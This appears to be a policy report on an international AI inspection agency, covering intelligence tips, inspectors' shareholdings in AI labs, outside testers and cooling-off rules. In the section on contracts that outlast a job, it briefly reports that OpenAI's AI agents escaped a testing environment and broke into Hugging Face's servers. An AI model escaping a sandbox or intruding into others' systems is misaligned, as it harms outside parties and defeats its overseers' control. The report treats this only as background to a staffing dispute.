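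The other criticism was that governments would share less if they got nothing back. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, argued that feedback lets a government test its sources. If a defector's claims keep proving false, the government can discount his other claims and send inspectors better leads. It can also see that inspectors are using its information properly. The institute wanted controlled two-way sharing, and distinguished this from using inspections for a government's own spying.

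This is a good argument, and the Iraq case supports it. The most useful thing London and Washington could have learned in early 2003 was that the sites they had named held none of the suspected weapons. But a government can learn that from a brief answer about its own tip, without seeing the inspectors' photographs or the names of the people they met.

It is hard to tell whether UNMOVIC lost any leads because of the one-way rule. UNMOVIC and the IAEA complained early on that the United States had given them nothing they could act on. On 9 January 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said the United States had begun sharing significant intelligence a few days earlier and was still withholding some. A month later the CIA's director said the inspectors had received information on every site of high or moderate value. The United States may have been protecting its sources, or it may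 have had little to offer, since there were no stockpiles to find.

The Carnegie Endowment (2002), an American think tank, wanted these exchanges managed by someone with an intelligence background who was trusted by the governments that supplied most of the information. Such a person would be quicker to spot a weak source. But most people with those qualifications would come from the supplying governments' own intelligence services, so appointing one would bring back the divided loyalties that damaged UNSCOM.

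### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose a government tells an AI agency that a warehouse near a port holds 20,000 undeclared AI chips. The agency should first have one official log the tip, recording who sent it, when, in what words and on what conditions, such as a ban on showing it to citizens of a certain country. After a few years, the agency could use the log to see how often each government had been right. But the log would miss tips that arrive informally. An official from the same government could mention the warehouse over dinner to a compatriot on the inspection team, who might then suggest inspecting it as if the idea were her own.

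Inspectors also can't tell from a log whether two governments are repeating the same source. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that a forged document about an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger had passed between the Italian, British, American and French governments, and that all of them had relied on it. Sir John Chilcot, the inquiry's chairman, objected that Britain had intelligence from several other sources and did not have the forgery when it made its assessment. An inspectorate that can't see those other sources can't settle such a dispute, so it should treat four governments that agree as one source until it learns otherwise.

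Next, the agency should check the tip against evidence it gathers itself. It could buy satellite images of the warehouse, look for a new power line or cooling equipment, and ask chip suppliers about missing shipments. Such checks can be quick: the IAEA needed less than a day to identify the Niger document as a forgery once it had a copy. Getting the copy was harder, and governments will often refuse to hand over the evidence behind a tip.

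Photographs can mislead too. Colin Powell told the Security Council that satellite images showed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before an inspection. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix replied that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and could just as easily show routine movements. An agency needs its own image analysts to make that kind of objection.

If the tip survives these checks, the agency has to decide whether to inspect. A government can steer this decision with accurate tips alone. It might send 50 about its rivals and none about its friends, and an agency that followed them all would produce a true but very lopsided picture of who was cheating. The best protection is for the agency to choose most sites by its own method and reserve a limited share of inspections for tips. Governments had suggested only about one in 14 of the sites UNMOVIC inspected.

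Only a few people should know about a government's tip before the inspection team leaves. The inspectors need to know what to look for, but most of them don't need to know which government sent the tip or how it got the information. But secrecy can go too far, as it did at UNSCOM. At least one person who sees the whole file should come from a country with no stake in the case and be able to take objections to the agency's governing body.

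After the inspection, the government that sent the tip should get the same formal report as every other member. If the agency decides to tell that government whether the tip was right, it should do so in writing, through the official who logged it. This would allow the feedback the institute wanted and leave a record that auditors could check. A private debriefing would leave no such record, and an inspector returning home might find it hard to refuse one.

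A government can learn something even if the agency tells it nothing. It can watch the warehouse by satellite, see the inspectors arrive and follow any trucks that leave. The agency can't prevent this, but it can make the surveillance less useful by visiting several sites at once, including some that nobody had mentioned.

An agency can also reduce its dependence on any one supplier. When Iraq objected to UNMOVIC's American U-2 flights, Blix proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones. He thought Iraq accepted the flights more easily once they looked like an international operation.

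### How the IAEA and the OPCW handle secrets

The IAEA Statute asks each member to give the agency whatever information the member judges helpful. Governments therefore choose which tips to send, and the agency can't demand the rest of what they know. Blix told the inquiry that under him the IAEA would never have tolerated inspectors who also worked for an intelligence service, "if we had known it". That condition is important because an agency can't dismiss inspectors for intelligence work it hasn't discovered.

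The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has a more open way to act on a member's suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but it must identify itself and supply the information behind its request. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote, if it finds the request frivolous or abusive. These rules make malicious tips risky for the sender, but they also seem to deter genuine ones, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

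Under the convention, staff also get confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must consider how well inspectors have protected secrets when it evaluates them.

The OPCW is also unusual in limiting how long most of its professional staff can stay, normally to seven years in total. Its members wanted no lifetime careers, so that its expertise would stay fresh and posts would keep opening up for people from other countries. AI changes much faster than chemistry, so fresh expertise would matter even more to an AI agency. The drawback is that many people leave knowing secrets. If an agency had 300 inspectors and a seven-year limit, more than 40 would leave every year, and some would go to work for defence ministries.

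### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The most serious current dispute over whether inspectors serve a state's enemies is between Iran and the IAEA. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors declared that Iran was breaking its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran's foreign ministry accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, of making the agency a partner in the war. Iranian officials had alleged for years that inspectors passed on the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

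Grossi answered that the agency had reported no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, and that the decision to attack was political. That addressed the charge that the agency's report had justified the war. He could not disprove the charge of spying, because an agency can't show that none of its staff ever talked to a foreign intelligence service.

Some of what Iran complains about is on the public record. The Board voted a day before the attack, and Israel supplied some of the information behind the agency's questions, including documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. But IAEA inspectors also took samples and found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, so the agency was not simply repeating what Israel said. The agency also reports the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to its members, including the states that bombed Iran. The claim that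 inspectors secretly passed information to Israel remains an allegation.

The distinction has not helped the IAEA regain access to Iran's key nuclear sites. Its inspectors have had none since the June 2025 war, according to the November 2026 Hürriyet Daily News article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but no other facility. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

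The agency can no longer say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. The bombing of its nuclear sites gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not it believed they were spies. But the dispute also shows a limit of the one-way rule, because an agency that keeps every secret it promised to keep can still publish, in a proper report, information that is useful to the inspected country's enemies.

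### What would be different for AI

A state could use stolen AI secrets much faster than most nuclear ones. If an inspector memorised the layout of a uranium enrichment plant, her government would save some design work but would still have to build the plant. But a model's weights are a file, so a government with a copy and suitable chips could run the model the same day, without paying to train it. An inspector could also take a lab's code, or a short description of a training method that had taken its researchers a year to find.

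The five-year secrecy agreements used for chemical weapons inspectors would be a weak defence against a leak that does its damage within hours. An AI agency would have to rely more on limiting the secrets its inspectors can obtain. Testers could work on computers inside the lab and leave with results but no weights or code. Inspectors from two rival countries could work side by side, with a record of every file they opened. The lab would still have to trust them not to pass on what they remembered.

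Weaknesses in a lab's security raise a different problem, because the agency's own report could help a thief. Suppose inspectors find that an attacker could copy a lab's weights through a poorly protected backup system. Telling all the agency's members would show several capable intelligence services where to break in. The agency should tell the lab first, check the repair, and only then send members the details. Until then, members would have to accept that the agency was withholding information from them, though the lab would probably tell its home government about the flaw anyway.

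Governments would also have a commercial reason to send selective tips. A surprise inspection that halted a training run for two weeks could cost a frontier lab a lot of money and help its foreign rivals, even if the inspectors found nothing. Tips from inside a lab would endanger the people who supplied them. If only ten employees knew about a secret training run and inspectors arrived asking about it, managers would have few suspects. To protect the source, the agency might have to wait or find a routine reason to visit.

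Instead of a one-way rule, one published draft for an AI agency would have it pass all its data to two states. That would be especially risky if a capable model found unknown flaws in widely used software while the agency was testing its hacking skills. An intelligence service could use such a flaw to break into computers around the world until someone fixed it. The agency should report any such flaw to the software's maker and not to any government, even the one whose tip led to the test.

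## How should staff ties of money and contract to AI companies be handled?

An engineer who leaves a frontier lab for an AI agency can refuse every instruction from her old employer and still have most of her wealth in its shares. She may also have signed agreements with the lab that still bind her after she leaves, and an oath of loyalty would not remove either tie.

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, and the sums have become very large. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. They also held about a billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to staff who stay long enough.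 EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the average employee's equity at about $43.9 million, based on roughly 5,300 employees.

That average is a poor guide to what a typical recruit would own, because it doesn't subtract the roughly $5 billion that holders must pay to use their options, and because early hires own far more than recent ones. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Still, Cameron cites an estimate that nearly every employee is worth at least $1 million and up to 2,800 are worth more than $10 million, so most candidates an agency recruited from Anthropic today would be millionaires.

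The engineer keeps her vested shares when she leaves the lab, but she normally loses her unvested grants. If the lab let those grants continue vesting while she worked for the agency, it would in effect be paying an inspector, and paying her more when its share price rose. Deferred pay, such as a bonus due in two years, doesn't rise with the share price, but the lab might be able to delay or dispute it. The agency should insist that, before her first day, the lab cancel her unvested grants or pay them out in cash, and settle any deferred pay.

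An inspector's relatives may have the same ties. If her husband works at the lab and holds its shares, a bad finding costs the household as much as if she held them herself, and may threaten his job. A rule on relatives should cover more than spouses and children. Anthropic's chief executive and its president are brother and sister, so if one of them joined the agency, a rule that left out siblings would let that person inspect the other's company.

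### Promises that outlast the job

Lab employees usually sign secrecy terms, and some have also signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they refused to sign a lasting promise not to disparage it. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

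The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. An inspector with $4 million in shares that a lab can cancel has much more to fear from the lab than from the stock market, and she can't easily know whether a critical inspection report would count as disparagement. An agency should not hire anyone bound by such a term until the lab has released her from it in writing.

Confidentiality terms are harder to handle, because labs have good reason to protect their training methods. But the same terms can stop a recruit from telling the agency where her old lab would hide a training run, and can leave a current lab employee unsure how much he can safely tell an inspector.

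A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how uncertain the limits can be. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

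OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

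The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

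Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute on the public evidence. The company may have had grounds for the dismissals that it can't describe without revealing the information it wants to protect. The reason it gave Wang did not involve METR, but she sees the dismissals as a warning to anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups. Whichever side is right, employees who watched this happen would reasonably become more careful about what they told evaluators. The dispute would have been easier to judge if OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing beforehand on what Korbak could share.

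An AI treaty could go further and require each member state to make secrecy terms unenforceable against anyone who gives the agency information within its mandate. The agency would then owe the lab a duty of secrecy. Labs would accept this more readily if staff had to use one official channel, since a lab is unlikely to tolerate an engineer informally telling an inspector about its methods.

### Five remedies and a $4 million holding

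Suppose an inspector earns $160,000 a year and owns $4 million in shares of a frontier lab. If one of her findings moves the share price by 1%, she gains or loses $40,000, three months' pay. If the finding delays an important model and the price falls by 10%, she loses $400,000, two and a half years' pay.

These movements are small for a lab's shares. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, so a holding worth $4 million at the offer price gained about $683,000. The volatility also hides misconduct, because no investigator could later identify from the share price the 1% fall that a softened report had prevented.

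An agency could respond in five ways, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Remedy | What happens | Her stake in a 1% move | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | She declares the shares to an ethics office | $40,000 | Her privacy, and staff to check the forms |
| Recusal | She stands aside from cases that affect the lab | $40,000, but she no longer decides those cases | Fewer people available for each inspection |
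| Blind trust | An independent trustee takes over the shares and manages them without telling her what he does | $40,000 until the trustee sells | Fees and delay |
| Divestiture | She sells the shares | Nothing | Tax, and any later rise in the price |
| Refusal to hire | The agency turns her down | Nothing | Her expertise |

Disclosure doesn't change her incentive, but it lets her managers guard against it. They can ask a colleague with no shares to repeat her tests, or move her to other work. The agency also has grounds to dismiss her if she lies. Staff should report the number and type of their holdings as well as their value, because options can be much more sensitive than shares to changes in the share price. If she holds options to buy at $60 when the price is $83, each option is worth $23 on paper. A 1% rise in the share price adds 83 cents, or 3.6%. On $4 million of such options, she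 would gain about $144,000, nearly a year's pay.

Recusal works well for a narrow task like testing one lab's model. It works less well when the work affects the whole industry, since a decision on how dangerous a model must be before it needs a licence would move every lab's shares. A strict recusal rule would also have to cover the lab's rivals, whose setbacks can help it, and would keep her off most frontier work. And it can leave an agency short of people. If 12 of its 20 model testers held shares in the same lab, only eight could test that lab's models, and they might not include the one who understood its methods. (An inspector who has sold everything may still need to stay away from her former colleagues' work for a time.)

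An inspector knows what she put into a blind trust, so it isn't blind until the trustee has sold the lab's shares and bought something else. If the trustee has no duty to sell, she will reasonably assume that he still has them. A trust is useful mainly for selling the shares gradually without letting her choose when, because she may know about a bad test result before investors do.

Divestiture is the only remedy that keeps the inspector but removes the $40,000 she would gain or lose from a 1% move in the lab's share price. She could put the money in a broad fund, even one that owned some of the lab's shares. If those shares made up 3% of the fund, her indirect holding would be $120,000, and a 1% move in their price would be worth $1,200 to her. But selling can be expensive. She may owe a large tax bill at once, though governments could let her defer it if she reinvested in diversified funds.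 If the lab's shares doubled during her time at the agency, she would also miss a gain of $4 million, or 25 years of her agency salary. Some of the best candidates would stay in their current jobs rather than accept these losses.

Refusing to hire candidates who won't sell their shares makes sense for the few posts with power over every lab, such as the head of inspections. A general ban on hiring shareholders would exclude nearly all of Anthropic's current staff, and few of them would sell before applying, with no promise of a job.

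A reasonable arrangement would require all staff to disclose their ties to AI companies. Those who inspect labs, test models or draft standards would also have to sell their shares within a fixed period, and recuse themselves from decisions affecting those companies until they had sold. The agency can't order an employee's spouse to sell shares or a sibling to leave a job, so it would have to rely on the employee's recusal in those cases. It could let accountants and translators keep their shares if they had no access to inspection files. That condition is needed because someone who learned early of a failed test could profit from it even without any influence over the agency's decisions.

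### Shares that are hard to sell

This arrangement assumes that the inspector can sell. Shares in a private company have no public market, and the company usually restricts who may buy them. She can sell mainly when the company organises a tender offer, in which it or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion through such sales.

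In August 2026 OpenAI spent about $7 billion buying shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, describes company-run sales as the main way employees get cash before a stock market listing, though some also sell in separate private deals. OpenAI's previous sale was ten months earlier. 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that the company had filed confidentially for a listing in June but had set no date. A new inspector with OpenAI shares might therefore have to wait most of a year to sell them, without knowing when the next opportunity would come.

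During that time, the lab she inspects would largely control whether she could end her conflict of interest. It could leave former employees out of the next sale, or hint that it might. A trustee would face the same restrictions and might need the lab's consent even to take over the shares. The inspector and everyone else would also know what the trust held.

Private shares are also hard to value. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in its October 2025 share sale and $852 billion by the following August, with only a few prices in between. An ethics officer who relied on last year's declaration could badly underestimate the conflict.

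Some employees won't want to sell their shares even when they can. In Anthropic's staff sale earlier in 2026, employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing. They were right to wait, but an inspector who did the same would be counting on a rise in the share price of a company she was supposed to judge.

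A listing solves the problem only gradually. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing sets dates before which holders can't resell some restricted shares. A recruit who joined an agency the week after the listing might have known the market price of her shares but not been allowed to sell them.

States could make sales possible by legally requiring every lab under the agency's supervision to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the agency, within 60 days and at the price of the last share sale or funding round. The lab would have no say over who qualified. The price would sometimes be unfair to one side, but otherwise an inspector's savings would depend on the lab's goodwill. The agency shouldn't buy the shares itself, because it would then own part of a company it was inspecting.

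### What the UN and the EU require

The UN's financial disclosure programme requires a confidential statement every year from officials at director level and above, and from staff who handle procurement or investments. The statement also covers their spouses and dependent children. These criteria suit an organisation whose main financial risks are in contracts and pension money. An AI agency couldn't copy them, because a technical specialist who tests models would probably rank below director and handle no procurement or investments. Its disclosure rule would have to depend on what staff decide and which files they can open.

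The UN's newest AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has told the public much less about its members' interests. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. A June 2025 draft of the resolution would have required members to disclose conflicts of interest, barred UN employees from serving and allowed no more than two members of any nationality, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

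The adopted resolution left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says this happened because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the UN's expert bodies on climate change and biodiversity, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

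The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. The limit on nationalities seems to have held, since IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes a list with two people each from the United States and Germany. The members' financial interests are harder to judge. CADE, a project that follows digital policy, describes the members as independent of governments and companies, while the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, notes that their backgrounds include the private sector. Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether a member who once worked for an AI company still owns its shares.

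Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report, in July 2026, contained no declarations of individual members' interests. It listed its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Members may have declared their interests privately, but without public declarations, a government that disliked the panel's conclusions could easily cast doubt on them.

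The AI panel could model its conflict-of-interest rules on those of other scientific bodies. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European practice for the AI panel, together with a committee that can require members to stand aside. Their article follows this advice by disclosing that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website's editors add that they too have taken Omidyar money. Readers can weigh both facts and still find the argument convincing.

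Publishing inspectors' full disclosures would help intelligence services looking for someone to recruit, because it would show which inspectors had money troubles or a relative at a particular lab. An AI agency might publish the names of the companies in which staff have interests, but show the amounts only to its ethics office and an outside auditor.

The EU has written stricter rules into law. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's (2025) call for applications says the panel's tasks include advising on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. This advice affects developers financially, because they have extra duties for any model in this category. Article 68 of the Act therefore requires experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Experts may not take instructions from anyone and must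 publicly declare their interests.

The EU requires experts on its panel to be independent of every AI provider, so an expert with shares in one lab could not comply by standing aside from that lab's cases. The EU can require this because the panel only advises, leaving enforcement to others, and can therefore draw on academics who keep their university posts. An agency that needed full-time inspectors with recent experience at frontier labs would have to let recruits become independent by selling their shares after being offered the job.

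### Who should choose and pay outside testers?

An agency with too few inspectors would be tempted to rely on tests by private firms. A firm can have a conflict of interest even if none of its employees owns shares in the lab it tests, because it may need that lab's next contract.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. At present, outside evaluations happen mostly when a frontier lab invites or commissions them, which gives the lab a large say in who does the testing, what they see and what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, but disputes about publishing the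 results soon followed.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, so strict agencies lost business. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors trusted them until the housing market collapsed. An AI lab that can choose among five testers has the same power over them, even if it never asks for a favourable report.

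Kalkar and colleagues would still make the companies pay for testing, since the companies create the risks and profit from the products. The companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would select, assign and pay the testers. American drug companies have paid for government review of their products in a similar way since 1992. Testers would get the same money whether a system passed or failed. They would get no bonus for finding more faults, because that would reward them for exaggerating. They also could not sell the company advice on fixing the faults they found.

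An overseer isn't fully independent of a company if it must keep asking the company for money, even if the company can't take back what it has already given. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. AI labs would need to owe the agency's fees as a legal debt, set by a formula they couldn't renegotiate after a bad report.

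The proposal's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a larger role for independent evaluation. Most of the institutions in their plan don't exist, and they acknowledge that the few qualified evaluators have close social and professional ties to lab staff. A fund can stop a lab from choosing its tester, but it can't supply testers who have never worked with the lab. They also adopt an existing recommendation that individuals stand aside if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in the evaluated company. That rule would not cover a tester with shares in a competitor.

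They would allow a company to object to a tester who had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications. This is fair because a lab shouldn't have to open its systems to someone who owns a stake in its rival. But companies could also use objections to remove the toughest testers. The agency could limit these objections with a deadline and an independent panel, as it would a host state's, and choose the replacement itself.

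An agency that sends its own salaried inspectors meets the main condition for independence, since the lab neither chooses nor pays them. It would lose that advantage if it accepted reports that labs had commissioned. When the agency has to use an outside firm, it should assign the firm, pay it from the common fund and own the results. The firm's testers should also face the same rules on shares as the agency's staff. Otherwise, an engineer who refused to sell her $4 million holding in a lab could join the firm and inspect that lab anyway.

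## Do limits on moving between the agency and AI companies work?

An inspector who has sold all her shares in a frontier lab may still hope to work there. Many governments impose cooling-off periods on departing officials to keep such hopes from affecting their decisions in office. The best studies suggest that these rules change where officials work next but have only a small or short-lived effect on how they treat companies while in office.

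Economists disagree about whether the hope of an industry job does any harm. One theory is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Another is that they enforce the rules more strictly, because companies want to hire people who know the rules well and have shown skill in applying them.

If officials trade favours for jobs, we would expect them to be most lenient towards their future employers, especially when those employers are hiring. We would also expect few to leave for industry while their agency is enforcing rules strictly. If officials are instead showing off their skills, the strict ones would be more likely to get the jobs, and more people would leave when enforcement is intense because their knowledge is worth most then. The public might not benefit even in the second case, because officials would have a reason to favour needlessly complex rules that companies need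 their help to understand, as Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) note in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that an official and a company can trade favours without making a deal, because the official can look at how the company has behaved in the past.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

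The strongest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Many of the examiners who decide patent applications leave after a few years for law firms that file them, where they can earn much more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

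Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points in the grant rate. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners were not picking the easy ones. The result also held when the study compared each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on those of other firms.

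The study also tested whether examiners might have had an innocent reason to like a particular firm. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. They favoured firms near the universities they had attended, but only if they later left for private practice. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Other inventors cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

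This is about as convincing as such evidence gets, but Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that it does not by itself justify restricting the jobs examiners can take later. Such limits might deter talented applicants, and the prospect of a better job might make examiners work harder even if it also biases them.

### Lawyers who sued companies for fraud

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

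In cases that ended in damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won more money than their colleagues. The toughest were those who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm in the top quarter for SEC work had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include SEC charges against the chief executive. Better lawyers may simply have won more and received better job offers, but the results held after several attempts to control for ability.

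There were some signs of favours too. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington who went to specialist firms, and for those whose new firms employed many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping a case early. Research on an AI agency would have the same problem, because a decision not to inspect a data centre leaves little to study. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

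Evidence on banking regulators is broader but less direct. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More staff left for the private sector at times and in states where regulators were taking more severe action against banks. This fits the theory that strictness makes officials more employable, but it doesn't show how any individual treated a future employer. Staff were also leaving sooner. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

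### What happens when governments restrict later jobs

American states introduced limits on officials' later jobs at different times, so researchers can compare states that had them with states that didn't. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) makes this comparison for the commissioners who regulate electricity prices. If commissioners had been doing favours for power companies, prices should have fallen once the laws made industry jobs harder to get.

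Prices for industrial customers fell by 5% to 9%, but the effect disappeared after four years. Household and commercial prices did not change. Law and Long suggest that power companies may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as lobbying harder, or that regulators eventually had to let prices catch up with costs.

The laws did affect careers. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those whose state barred them from working on their old cases were less likely to move to the private sector. They had also served about three years less, though the sample is small. Shorter service would be a serious problem for an AI agency, which would have to train replacements more often.

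Some officials also accept lower pay to avoid such restrictions. Senior US officials who earn above a certain salary may not contact their former agency to influence it for a year after they leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined pay records for 22 million federal employees and found suspicious clusters of staff just below that salary in 35 agencies. In those agencies, about 31% of staff were holding their pay down, by an average of $11,000. SEC staff were exempt until 2013 and began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

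Agencies with these clusters also issued fewer and less costly rules, which suggests that their staff were lenient toward industry. But those agencies differ from others in many ways, so the job rule may not explain the difference. In the paper's economic model, abolishing the one-year ban would increase recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. These estimates suggest that a short ban reduces leniency slightly and has very little effect on recruitment.

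An AI agency should base its limits on what staff do, because people can avoid a limit based on salary or rank by turning down a promotion. An engineer who decides whether a model has passed its safety test should face the limits even if she is junior.

### How far these findings apply to AI inspectors

The studies all concern American officials, and their findings differ by agency. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a review that makes the same point about the wider literature. An AI inspectorate would resemble the patent office in some ways and the SEC in others.

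In the patent study, the firm that might hire the examiner also wanted the patent, so a strict decision directly harmed her prospective employer. The letter announcing the decision carried her name, and her supervisor was usually too busy to check her work. An SEC lawyer mostly fought companies, but her future employer was a law firm that earned fees from defending them, and such a firm might like to hire a lawyer who had just beaten it.

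A frontier lab would be both the inspected party and the tester's likely next employer, as in the patent study. A strict test could delay the lab's release, and the lab would know who had run it. But labs also need people who can find dangerous flaws in their models, and finding one in a rival's model would demonstrate that skill. A tester might therefore be strict in technical work, where her skill is visible, and lenient on questions of judgement, such as whether a known flaw is serious enough to stop a release. The agency could give those judgements to a panel and report the result without saying how each member voted.

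An AI agency would also find it hard to detect favouritism in its own records. Suppose inspectors normally pass 63% of models, the same as the share of applications the patent office grants, but pass 73% of those from their future employers. To detect that difference reliably, an auditor would need about 340 decisions on future employers' models and another 340 on other models. If the agency made 50 decisions a year in total, collecting that many would take at least 14 years.

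The national studies also contain very little information about officials who later work for another government, such as an inspector who hopes for a post in a defence ministry.

### Cooling-off rules at the UN and in the EU

International organisations already limit what some staff may do after they leave. The UN's strictest rule, a 2006 bulletin by the Secretary-General, covers staff involved in buying goods and services, not in regulation. The EU's Staff Regulations apply to all its officials but leave most decisions to the institution that employed them.

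| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN procurement staff | Work for a supplier whose contracts they handled in their last three years | One year |
| UN procurement staff | Contact the UN for someone else about procurement matters they handled in that time | Two years |
| EU officials | Take a job related to their last three years' work, if their institution forbids it as a conflict with its interests | Two years |
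| Senior EU officials | Lobby their former institution on matters they handled in their last three years | One year, as a general rule |

The UN procurement rule would be easy to adapt. For a year after leaving the agency, an inspector could not join any lab she had inspected in her last three years there. This rule is clearer than the EU's case-by-case approach, which leaves departing officials unsure whether their institution will approve a job. But the EU can attach conditions, for example letting an official join a lab if she stays out of its dealings with regulators.

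A ban on contacts alone would be too weak. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a one-year rule stopped him from appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients. The American watchdog group POGO observed in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that he could still advise the firm behind the scenes. A former AI inspector could do more damage in the same way. Without contacting her old colleagues, she could tell a lab which signs of a hidden training run the agency looks for.

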